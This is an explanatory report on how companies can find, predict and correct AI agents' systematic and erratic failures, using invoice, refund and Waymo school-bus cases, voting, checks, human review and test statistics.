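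If that explains the gap, the value of such an agent depends heavily on whether its user can tell the two kinds of task apart. To expect four successes in five, a company could hand over tasks of the easier kind up to 6.4 hours long if it could identify them, but would otherwise have to limit all tasks to 21 minutes.

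## How are systematic deficits anticipated and corrected?

A company that can tell which tasks an agent handles well can give it far more work. To find out which tasks those are, someone has to find a recurring failure, describe the class of tasks where it occurs, and confirm the description on fresh examples. The company can then keep the agent away from those tasks, or correct the failure and retest similar cases to see what the correction missed.

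### From a failure to a class

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 supplier invoices, enters the amounts in a company's accounts and gets 200 wrong. A clerk reviewing the errors notices that 120 are on invoices that use a comma as the decimal mark, where one thousand two hundred and fifty euros appears as €1.250,00. There are 400 such invoices, so the agent fails on 30% of them and on less than 1% of the rest.

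That is a strong pattern, but a clerk who compares the errors by supplier, currency, language, length and many other features will usually find some pattern by chance. If each of 20 independent features has a 5% chance of looking important by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company should therefore test the description on invoices that the clerk didn't use to come up with it. It could make 100 pairs of invoices that differ only in whether the amount has a decimal comma or a decimal point. If the agent fails on about 30 of the invoices with commas and one of those with points, the test supports the description.

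Testing fresh examples also shows more precisely which inputs the agent gets wrong. The agent may read €12,50 correctly and fail only on amounts above a thousand, which contain both a point and a comma. If 130 of the 400 invoices include such amounts and contain nearly all of the 120 errors, a person needs to check only those 130 instead of all 400.

The benefit of a correction depends on how much of the problem the description covers. If e is the error rate, c the share of errors that fall in the described class, and f the share of those that the correction removes, then:

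remaining error rate = e × (1 − c × f)

Here the error rate e is 2%, and c, the share of errors in the class, is 0.6. A correction that fixes 90% of the errors in the class leaves an error rate of 0.92%, and a perfect one still leaves 0.8%, because 80 of the 200 errors are outside the class.

The formula assumes that the correction causes no new errors, which is one reason to test nearby cases afterwards. For example, a rule that treats every comma as a decimal mark would read $1,250 as one dollar and twenty-five cents. Testing may also show that the class is wider than it looked. A rule written for German invoices may fail on Swiss ones, where the same amount is often written as 1'250.00.

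### Finding failures behind a faulty answer key

Before deployment, testers have no errors from live use to study, so they look for failures on benchmarks, which contain mistakes of their own. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimize wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. Leading models still failed on some simple tasks in these "platinum benchmarks", including elementary-school word problems. The researchers analysed the failures and found previously unidentified patterns of problems on which the models consistently struggled.

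Errors in a test's answer key can hide such patterns. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 30 questions, and a model answers those 30 correctly but gets 10 of the others wrong. It loses 40 marks, 30 of them because of the key. A developer who samples those 40 questions and keeps finding errors in the key may well conclude that the model has mastered the test. Correcting the key leaves only the model's 10 mistakes, and a feature that six of them share is then easy to see.

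The corrections also have to cover questions a model appears to answer correctly. If the answer key is wrong and the model makes the same mistake, its answer is marked correct and nobody rereads the question.

The models Vendrow and colleagues tested in their February 2025 study are well behind current ones, so particular weaknesses they found may no longer exist. The method is still useful because testers who know the pattern behind a failure can write as many new problems of that kind as they need, instead of repeating failed questions that a newer model may have seen in training.

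### Predicting failures in advance

One way to anticipate a deficit before it causes an error is to compare what a task demands with what the system can do. According to Morris and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues proposed scales of cognitive difficulty in 2025 as an alternative to benchmark scores and used them to map the uneven abilities of models.

METR's time horizon is a simple version of the same idea that uses only one scale, the time a person needs for a task. That scale probably leaves out something important, since Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have failed on more short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest.

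A tester who rates tasks on several scales can look for the reason an agent fails. Suppose tasks are rated from 0 to 5 for how much reading and how much planning they require, and an agent's success rate falls to half at level 4 for reading and at level 2 for planning. The agent can probably summarize a report that needs level 3 reading and hardly any planning, but it will probably fail to arrange a meeting that needs level 4 planning, even if a person could do that in ten minutes.

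Morris and colleagues compare three kinds of profile that a tester might draw up.

- A profile of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, needs only ten to twenty categories, so it is easy to read. But without research linking those abilities to practical work, an employer can't tell what a high or low score means for a job.
- A profile of practical skills is closer to what an employer wants to know, but the list can become very long. One US database contains 232 work activities, and a European one contains about 14,000 skills.
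- A profile based on the tasks for which people already use AI indicates where errors would matter most. It necessarily lags behind events, because people have to use the systems first.

Like the jaggedness index, all three are too coarse to distinguish between nearly identical tasks. An employer can use a profile to anticipate trouble with planning, but not with an abbreviation such as "Friday AM".

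A finer method is to train a second program on the agent's past successes and failures to estimate, from the text of a new task, the chance that the agent will succeed. The company would then accept the agent's work only when the estimate is above, say, 95%.

Such a predictor learns from familiar tasks, but the company needs it most on unfamiliar ones. If the company has invoices from eleven countries, it should therefore train the predictor on invoices from ten and test it on those from the eleventh. Splitting all the invoices at random would put near-copies of the test cases into the training data and make the predictor look better than it is. The agent's own confidence ratings require no such training, but in the Princeton tests, the most accurate agent's ratings distinguished its successes from its failures barely better than chance.

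### Why people misjudge where a system will fail

Most users have neither a profile nor a predictor, and they judge an AI system much as they would a colleague. They assume that if it can handle a difficult contract, it can handle a simple one. This reasoning was a poor guide in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with management consultants, where similar-looking tasks had opposite results. According to Morris and colleagues, the experiment also found no correlation between how difficult people thought a task was and whether AI could take it over. Larger models' failures on easy items are further evidence against this reasoning.

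As a result, according to Gans, users make two mistakes. They give the system tasks on which it is unreliable, and they keep for themselves tasks it would do well. The second mistake is probably harder to notice, because it produces no wrong answer and only wastes the user's time.

Experience should correct both mistakes, but Gans argues that it does so slowly. He models a user who tries the system on individual tasks and infers from the results how reliable it is on similar ones. Learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when success on one task is weak evidence about similar tasks. For example, if a worker's tasks vary in three ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are 1,000 combinations. At 20 tasks a day, trying each combination once would take at least 50 working days, and one success would be little evidence that the system is reliable on that combination.

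A user who stops using an AI system for a kind of task after one bad answer won't find out whether that answer was a rare error or whether an update has since fixed the problem.

Users also encounter the system's weak areas more often than the number of those areas would suggest, just as a walker on Gans's bridge spends more time on the long spans. If the points where the AI knows the answer are randomly placed, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

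Greater capability shrinks the gaps without making them more even. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span of the bridge. The walker still spends most of the crossing on the longer spans, but the average span the walker experiences falls to 3.4 metres, well within the 6-metre limit, so the walker can now cross without seeing the pylons. Gans concludes that a map of a system's weaknesses is most valuable while the system is too unreliable to use without one, and becomes less valuable once the system passes that point. This theoretical result concerns tasks along a single line, so it suggests how mapping and capability interact but can't show how close any real system is to that point.

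A developer can check whether users' expectations are wrong by comparing the profile of abilities that benchmarks measure with the profile that users perceive, as Morris and colleagues propose. A large difference may mean that users are not getting the system's best performance, perhaps because they write poor prompts. It may also mean that the benchmark's tasks are unlike the ones people bring to the system.

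### What each correction requires

Once a company has found a deficit, it can choose between several corrections, and they require different knowledge.

| Correction | What the company needs to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, such as a calculator | Which operation fails | The system enters the wrong input, or doesn't use the tool |
| A narrower operating domain | A condition, observable beforehand, that goes with the failure | Failures occur outside that condition, and the company loses work the system could have done |
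| Routing to a person | How to recognize a doubtful case before the system acts | The person gives the wrong answer |
| Targeted retraining | What the right behaviour is, with examples from the whole class | Variants missing from the examples still fail, or other abilities change |

Giving a system a tool requires the least knowledge about individual tasks. If an agent sends every multiplication to a calculator, nobody has to find out which multiplications it gets wrong. Morris and colleagues note that calculators, search engines and similar tools can substantially change what a system can do, so a profile of the model without tools may misrepresent the product a company buys. But a calculator only corrects arithmetic, so if the agent wrongly decides to subtract the five small kiwis, its answer will still be wrong.

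Narrowing a system's operating domain, the conditions and tasks for which it is approved, doesn't require knowing why the system fails. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, narrowed its cars' domain after an empty car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a defect report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more of the conditions in which they were likely to meet floods on faster roads. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The restriction could take effect at once because it depended on weather and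 maps, but it presumably also prevented some trips that the cars would have completed safely.

Failures in construction zones were harder to contain. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones on freeways. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

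The April measures had evidently not covered the whole class. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it found and addressed the underlying causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The new version addressed both causes by recognizing construction zones better and giving them more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also covered uncertain cases by slowing the car when it might be in a construction zone.

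Targeted retraining seems the most natural way to correct a system that learned its behaviour, but it is hard to know how far an improvement extends. A Stanford project described by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tested more than 500 image-recognition models on animal species, medical images of cancer and satellite photographs. It measured accuracy on images like those in training and on slightly different ones, recognition of unfamiliar images, calibration, and resistance to deliberate tampering.

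Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped models handle slightly different images but did not clearly improve calibration or their ability to recognize unfamiliar ones. The exception was starting from a model already trained on a large, general dataset, which improved an overall score by more than 10% but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images.

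These were older image models, and today's language models all begin with such general training. The result is therefore a reason for caution about narrow retraining, but it doesn't show how well such retraining works now. It is also encouraging, because the measures are separate and developers seem able to improve one without damaging the others. Morris and colleagues suggest that further training towards specific goals might make a model's abilities more uneven, though they did not test this.

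### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses lasted longer than its trouble with floods or freeways, and public records document each step. In Texas, drivers must stop and wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Georgia, like Texas, has a problem with drivers who don't stop, and in September 2025 a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta.

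NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo's cars on 17 October, based on a single incident. Because the cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged that earlier similar incidents were likely. That inference would be much weaker for one careless human driver, but Waymo's cars share their software, so if one has a systematic deficit, the others will probably make the same mistake in the same situation.

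Waymo's engineers identified a cause that month. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release of 20 August, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem until another part of the software changed, which is a good reason to repeat old tests after every update.

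Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

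The Austin school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, told Waymo on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since the company's 5 November letter about the update. This was weak evidence that the update didn't work, because some of the cars involved may not have received it yet.

Later incidents are harder to explain away. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour test in early December, for which the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. Such a short test in a parking lot could easily miss a fault that depends on traffic or appears only once in hundreds of encounters.

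Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district's total was 23 by late January, up from at least 19 when Waymo announced the recall, though School Transportation News reports 24 by mid-January. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that occurred before the August release must have had a different cause.

One of the later incidents involved a person as well as the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past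 the extended stop arms.

The car had done its part in routing the decision to a person: it had stopped, detected that the case might be special and requested help before acting. The person then gave the wrong answer. Changing how the software weighs waiting against clearing the way would probably not have prevented this. A company that relies on remote assistants needs to measure their accuracy on the cases the cars refer to them, which may be harder than average for people too.

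Hafezizadeh also said that some cars had not stopped for the bus at all. The recall describes a different failure, in which a car that is stopped or stopping sets off again too early. If he is right, the recall omits at least one kind of failure.

Waymo could have guarded against every cause of the failures, known or unknown, by narrowing its operating domain. The district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it had a better fix. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Hafezizadeh said Waymo disagreed with the demand, and the district was still repeating it in January. The restriction would have removed more than eight hours of service each day, probably including some of the busiest, so it was a much more burdensome precaution than avoiding flooded roads.

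Waymo defends its cars by saying they safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Human drivers do badly in these situations. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Waymo's cars may well be safer than the average driver, but a fair comparison would need the number of buses each group met, and it wouldn't show whether the correction worked.

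NHTSA began investigating again later in 2026 with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

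The count alone doesn't show that the correction failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before every car had the new software, and the period since then is much longer, so violations may have become less frequent even if more have occurred since the change. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

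Waymo found a deficit that led its cars to pass stopped buses, traced the cause and updated every affected car within eight weeks of the first known incident. But it defined the class of failures by that cause, counting only cars that set off because their software assessed that they were in the way. Passing the bus endangers a child crossing the road whatever the cause. A company can manage a deficit only if it knows which failures belong to the class and its correction covers all of them, so Waymo's tests needed to include everything that could make a car pass a stopped bus, including a wrong answer from the remote assistant.

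## Which remedies work when failures are erratic?

Waymo's engineers could correct a failure once they had traced its cause. Agent B gets a tenth of refunds wrong in no visible pattern, so the retailer has no cause to trace and no class of refunds to keep away from the agent. The retailer can still run the agent several times on each refund and take the majority decision, check each decision before it takes effect, or send doubtful cases to a person. Which of these helps depends largely on whether the agent would get the same refund wrong again on another run.

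### What a vote can correct

Suppose an agent decides each refund correctly in 80% of runs, and each run is independent of the others. If the retailer runs it five times and takes the majority decision, that decision is right whenever at least three runs are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If an agent has an 80% chance of handling each refund correctly on every run, and the runs are independent, taking the majority answer from five runs cuts errors from 20% to about 6%. Voting doesn't help an agent with the same average accuracy that always passes 80% of variants and always fails the other 20%. Its five runs agree on every refund, so the vote costs five times as much and changes nothing. Voting can also make results worse: if the agent gets a particular refund right in only 40% of runs, a majority of five gets it right 32% of the time.

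The agents in this table are all right in 80% of single runs.

| How the failures are spread | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails in 20% of runs | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| A fifth of tasks fail every time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A third of tasks fail in 60% of runs, the rest never | 77% | 76% | 67% |

The retailer can find out which row it is in by running a sample of tasks twice, since the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to identify the row. Both runs fail on 4% of tasks in the first row, 20% in the second and 12% in the third.

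These figures assume a choice between approving and refusing, where all wrong answers are the same. If the agent has to name an amount, the most common answer can be right even when most answers are wrong. For example, if an agent gives the correct amount in 40% of runs and each of four wrong amounts in 15%, the correct amount will usually win the vote, given enough runs.

Real agents seem to differ substantially from the case in the first row. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised the accuracy of Mehta's agents by at most 2 percentage points. With independent errors, an agent that is 80% accurate would have gained almost 10.

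### A million steps without an error

The most impressive success of voting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

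Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. For each move, the software collected replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree, the right answer wins with probability

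p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 0.999 and the required lead is three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the system solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. With a required lead of two, that falls to about 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even longer tasks are feasible in principle.

This calculation depends on splitting the task into single moves. If each reply covered 1,000 moves, only 37% of replies would be entirely correct, and each vote would cost a thousand times as much. The cost of reaching a decision rises exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

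Meyerson and colleagues also threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones. (Hägele and colleagues found that longer runs on the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones. But they tested hard questions, which can need long reasoning, while a long reply about a single disk suggests that the model is confused.)

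Long replies were too rare for this rule to change the average error rate much. It mattered because of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves in the whole puzzle, but there were many more when the software accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. This problem had not appeared in an earlier trial, in which the researchers ran a random sample of 10,000 moves twice and no move went wrong both times. A few of the million moves were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. If 60% of the model's replies had been wrong on even one move, the vote would have chosen the wrong answer for that move 77% of the time, and any such error would have made the whole solution fail.

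Several features of the puzzle made the result possible:

- The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- The steps were tiny and much alike, and everything needed for one fitted into a short prompt.
- Two correct answers matched exactly, so a program could count the votes.
- At every step, the correct answer was the most likely one.
- The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate and choose the lead before paying for the full run.

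Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, so their result mainly demonstrates error correction. Like the puzzle, a refund decision includes small steps with one right answer, such as working out whether a customer returned a lamp within 30 days. But deciding whether a scratch counts as a fault isn't such a step. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from agents that work out for themselves how to split up the multiplication of long numbers. It is still unclear whether most valuable work can be split this finely.

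### Voting over reworded requests

If the travel company sends the booking agent five copies of a request for "Friday AM", the agent may make the same mistake every time. The company could instead have a program reword the request in five ways and then take the majority booking. If each wording has an independent 80% chance of success, the majority is right 94% of the time, even if the agent always gives the same result for a given wording. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts for the error-prone moves in their task, but they didn't test it.

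This remedy makes stronger assumptions than an ordinary vote. The rewritten requests have to keep the original meaning, and a program that misreads "Friday AM" will repeat the mistake in all five. The agent has to handle most of the wordings correctly. Above all, the failures have to come from the wording and not from the task.

GPT-5's failures on IFEval++ show how much the last assumption matters. Its failures with forbidden words were so scattered that it passed at least eight of the ten versions of every instruction. Its failures to reply in capitals were more concentrated. It failed an average of three and a half versions of each instruction affected, so it may well have failed a majority of versions for some. This is only an illustration, because some versions set different tasks and a majority vote doesn't work for long answers such as blog posts. Voting over rewordings suits requests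 with a short answer, such as a date or an amount.

### Different systems, the same mistakes

The retailer could give the request to several systems instead of rewording it. Engineers tried this with conventional software long before language models. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions hardly ever failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. The versions shared failures partly because different programmers found the same cases difficult.

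There is even more reason to expect language models to fail together, since developers train them on similar text in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting two models as alike just because both are accurate. Two models that chose their wrong answers at random would match a third of the time on a question with four options.

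Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlap substantially, and more so when the models share a developer or base architecture. Accurate models also share more errors than inaccurate ones. This may be because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and good models tend to choose those, but the measure can't separate this from other causes. Whatever the cause, a retailer that buys a second excellent model to check the first gets less protection than it would expect from the two models' accuracy.

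Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much protection is lost when language models act as judges of other systems' answers. In their main set of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

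which agrees with their estimate. Adding judges soon stops helping, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They also found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does, and recommend choosing it with a set of trusted examples.

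A second system can still help when the correlation is 0.21. Suppose the retailer has two agents that each get 10% of refunds wrong, and accepts a decision only when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of refunds and they would disagree on 18%. With a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong on about 2.9% (0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9) and they disagree on 14%. The retailer would still remove most of its errors by sending the disagreements to a person, but nearly three times as many would get through as if the errors were independent. Two copies of the same model could do much worse. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their separate failure rates.

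### Three remedies tested on IFEval++

A vote only compares answers with each other, so the retailer can do better if it can check each answer against the requirements. Suppose an agent is right in 40% of independent runs. A majority vote over five runs is then right 32% of the time, but at least one of the five answers is right 92% of the time, and the retailer could find it with a perfect check.

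Dong and colleagues tested rejection sampling as one of three ways to raise scores on IFEval++. They had a model write several answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and counted the prompt as passed if any answer met the requirements. The score was the share of instructions for which a model passed all ten versions. With one answer per prompt, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored at least 12 percentage points below Llama-3.3-70B. With three answers, both scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B did with one. The gains levelled off at about 12 answers.

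The comparison favors the small models, because they had three attempts and a check that never erred. Such a check is realistic for requirements such as a word limit, which a few lines of code can test. Dong and colleagues warn that the method may be hard to extend to tasks without a suitable checker. Refund decisions are such a task, since a program that could recognize every correct decision would make the retailer's agent unnecessary.

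Dong and colleagues' second remedy was training. They took about 6,600 new variants of the IFEval instructions, had Llama-3.3-70B answer each up to 16 times, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the answers that passed. After 200 training steps, the share of instructions that Qwen2.5-7B handled in all ten versions rose from 34.8% to more than 45%. The same amount of training on a general set of instructions lowered that share slightly, so training on close variants helped more than general training. But the training variants came from the same 541 instructions as the test, and only exact duplicates were removed, so the gain may be much smaller on new kinds of instructions. Even after training on the variants, the model still failed at least one version of more than half of the instructions.

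The third remedy was to predict, before a model answers, whether it will follow a prompt, so that a company could reword the prompt or send it elsewhere. Dong and colleagues tested three signals on two models, using 1,200 prompts for each, half of which the model had followed. The table gives each signal's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
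| The model's stated confidence, from 0 to 9 | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| How predictable the model finds the prompt's wording | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| A probe of the model's internal state | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The probe is a simple statistical formula applied to the numbers inside the model after it has read the prompt. Dong and colleagues fitted it to 400 other prompts with known results. Its success means that some failures that look erratic from outside leave a trace inside the model, but its predictions were still far from dependable. Its figures may be a little high, because the researchers chose the model's best layer using the same prompts on which they report results. To use the probe, a company needs access to the model's internals, which it usually doesn't have if it rents the model over the Internet.

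Simpler measures had mixed results. Telling a model that it was highly skilled at following instructions didn't help. Giving it more time to reason usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

### Imperfect checks

Most practical checks miss some errors and reject some good answers. Suppose the retailer's check catches 90% of agent B's wrong decisions and wrongly rejects 5% of its right ones, and B tries again after each rejection. If B's errors are independent from run to run, it takes an average of 1.16 runs per refund, and only 1.2% of the final decisions are wrong.

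If B instead always fails on the same refunds, retries increase errors, because each new attempt is also wrong and gives the check another chance to miss the error. If the check has an independent 10% chance of missing it each time, it lets through 27% of these refunds within three attempts and 72% within twelve. Errors among all refunds would then be 2.7% and 7.2%. The retailer should therefore limit the number of attempts and send whatever still fails to a person.

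How much computation or time a check takes depends on what it has to establish. A few lines of code can confirm, with almost no computation, that a refund isn't larger than the purchase. Judging whether the agent applied the returns policy correctly takes another model call for every decision, or several minutes of a person's time.

A cascade, in which a cheaper judge is followed by a better one, has the same weakness as a vote between similar models, because the judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialized decision models as graders of work against a written rubric. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than they agreed with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at a high effort setting, so combining the two kinds in a cascade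 gained little. The study could not establish why they shared these errors, but possible explanations include reading the rubric too literally and learning similar habits in training. The human graders disagreed with each other on some cases, so some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An agent can also abstain (decline to answer) or escalate (pass the case to a person). Pan and colleagues argue that a system that does either when it recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete has behaved reliably, and that an assessment should count this as a success. That seems right only if the assessment also reports how often the system abstains or escalates, because an agent that escalated every refund would make no mistakes but would be useless.

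Suppose agent B processes 1,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong. A warning signal flags 300 of the 1,000, including 70 of the wrong ones. If a person corrects those 70, 30 errors remain and the error rate falls from 10% to 3%. Flagging 300 refunds at random would catch only 30 errors on average and leave an error rate of 7%. At three minutes per refund, reviewing the flagged cases takes 15 hours, compared with 50 hours to check everything. A customer whose refund wasn't flagged still faces a 4.3% chance of an error, because 30 of those 700 refunds are wrong.

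How good does the signal have to be? If right and wrong decisions have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, flagging the most doubtful 30% gives these results:

| AUROC of the signal | Errors caught | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 30% | 7.0% |
| 0.54 | 35% | 6.5% |
| 0.76 | 64% | 3.6% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 3.0% |

The second row matches the stated confidence of the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests. The third matches the probes in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Those probes would be quite useful if they performed as well on refunds.

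Rabanser and colleagues say such confidence scores are meant to help a user decide whether to act, verify or defer. Good calibration is not enough for this. Suppose agent B is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every decision, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a wrong refund costs the retailer $50 and a review costs $3, the expected loss is $5 per decision, and the retailer should review every refund. If a wrong refund costs $20, the expected loss is $2, and the retailer should review none. The retailer can use the scores to work out which policy is cheaper, but not which refunds to review, because every score is the same.

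Poor calibration is easier to repair than a confidence score that doesn't distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose an agent states 99% confidence when it is right and 97% when it is wrong. It is badly overconfident about its errors, but a threshold of 98% separates them perfectly from its correct decisions. The retailer can learn what the scores mean by checking a few hundred decisions. If the score were the same for every case, no such adjustment could help identify the errors.

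### How well people catch rare errors

The fall from 10% to 3% assumes that the reviewer catches every error among the flagged cases. People are less reliable than that when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

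These figures are only a rough guide, because reading refund decisions differs from searching images. Of the 300 flagged refunds, 70 (23%) are wrong. If the reviewer missed 7% to 30% of those errors, 5 to 21 more would get through, and the final error rate would be between 3.5% and 5.1%. The reviewer may also overturn some of the 230 correct decisions.

Improving the agent could make the reviewer worse. If B's error rate fell to 1% and the signal stayed as good, only 7 of the 300 flagged refunds would be errors. A reviewer who approved 98% of a day's cases would have little reason to suspect the next one. Pan and colleagues list this tendency to trust the machine, known as automation bias, among the human conditions that can turn a technical fault into a failure.

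Reviewers can also be wrong about a case they examine closely, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus. The retailer can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding refunds with known mistakes to the queue. This also makes errors more common, which may help the reviewers stay alert. The retailer should also send some unflagged refunds to review, because otherwise nobody will notice if the signal stops working.

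### The case for random errors

There is a good argument that random errors are easier to fix. If agent B's errors are independent from run to run, taking the majority decision from five runs reduces its error rate from 10% to 0.9%, and nobody has to understand why the errors happen. Agent A fails on every refund in a foreign currency. If the retailer hasn't noticed this, all five runs of A will make the same wrong decision on those refunds, and the error rate will stay at 10%. The agreement between runs will also make the wrong decisions look trustworthy.

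The argument is correct for errors of that kind, and the Towers of Hanoi result shows how much repetition can achieve against them. But it covers only some of the errors a deployer would call erratic. Most of the errors made by Mehta's Claude agent, for example, were consistently wrong answers, which repetition would not have removed. If agent B always fails on the same tenth of refunds and nobody can see what those refunds have in common, voting won't remove the errors, and the retailer can't identify a class of refunds to send to a person.

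The retailer can find these errors by comparing B's decisions with ones known to be correct, but not by comparing B's runs with each other. If an experienced clerk independently decides 500 refunds, the retailer should find about 50 that B gets wrong. Running B again on those 50 would show how many a vote among its runs could correct. The clerk could then check whether the remaining refunds have something in common, such as payment by gift card. If they do, the retailer could stop sending similar refunds to B.

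## What can testing establish about risk when failures are erratic?

A clerk can find agent B's errors in a sample of 500 refunds because B makes so many of them. If the retailer improves B until only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 500 will contain no errors 95% of the time. An agent that makes ten times as many mistakes would still produce a clean sample 61% of the time, so the clerk would probably be unable to tell the two apart.

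### What a clean test shows

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. After 500 clean refunds, the bound is 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the retailer needs about 47,000 trials to reach the same bound.

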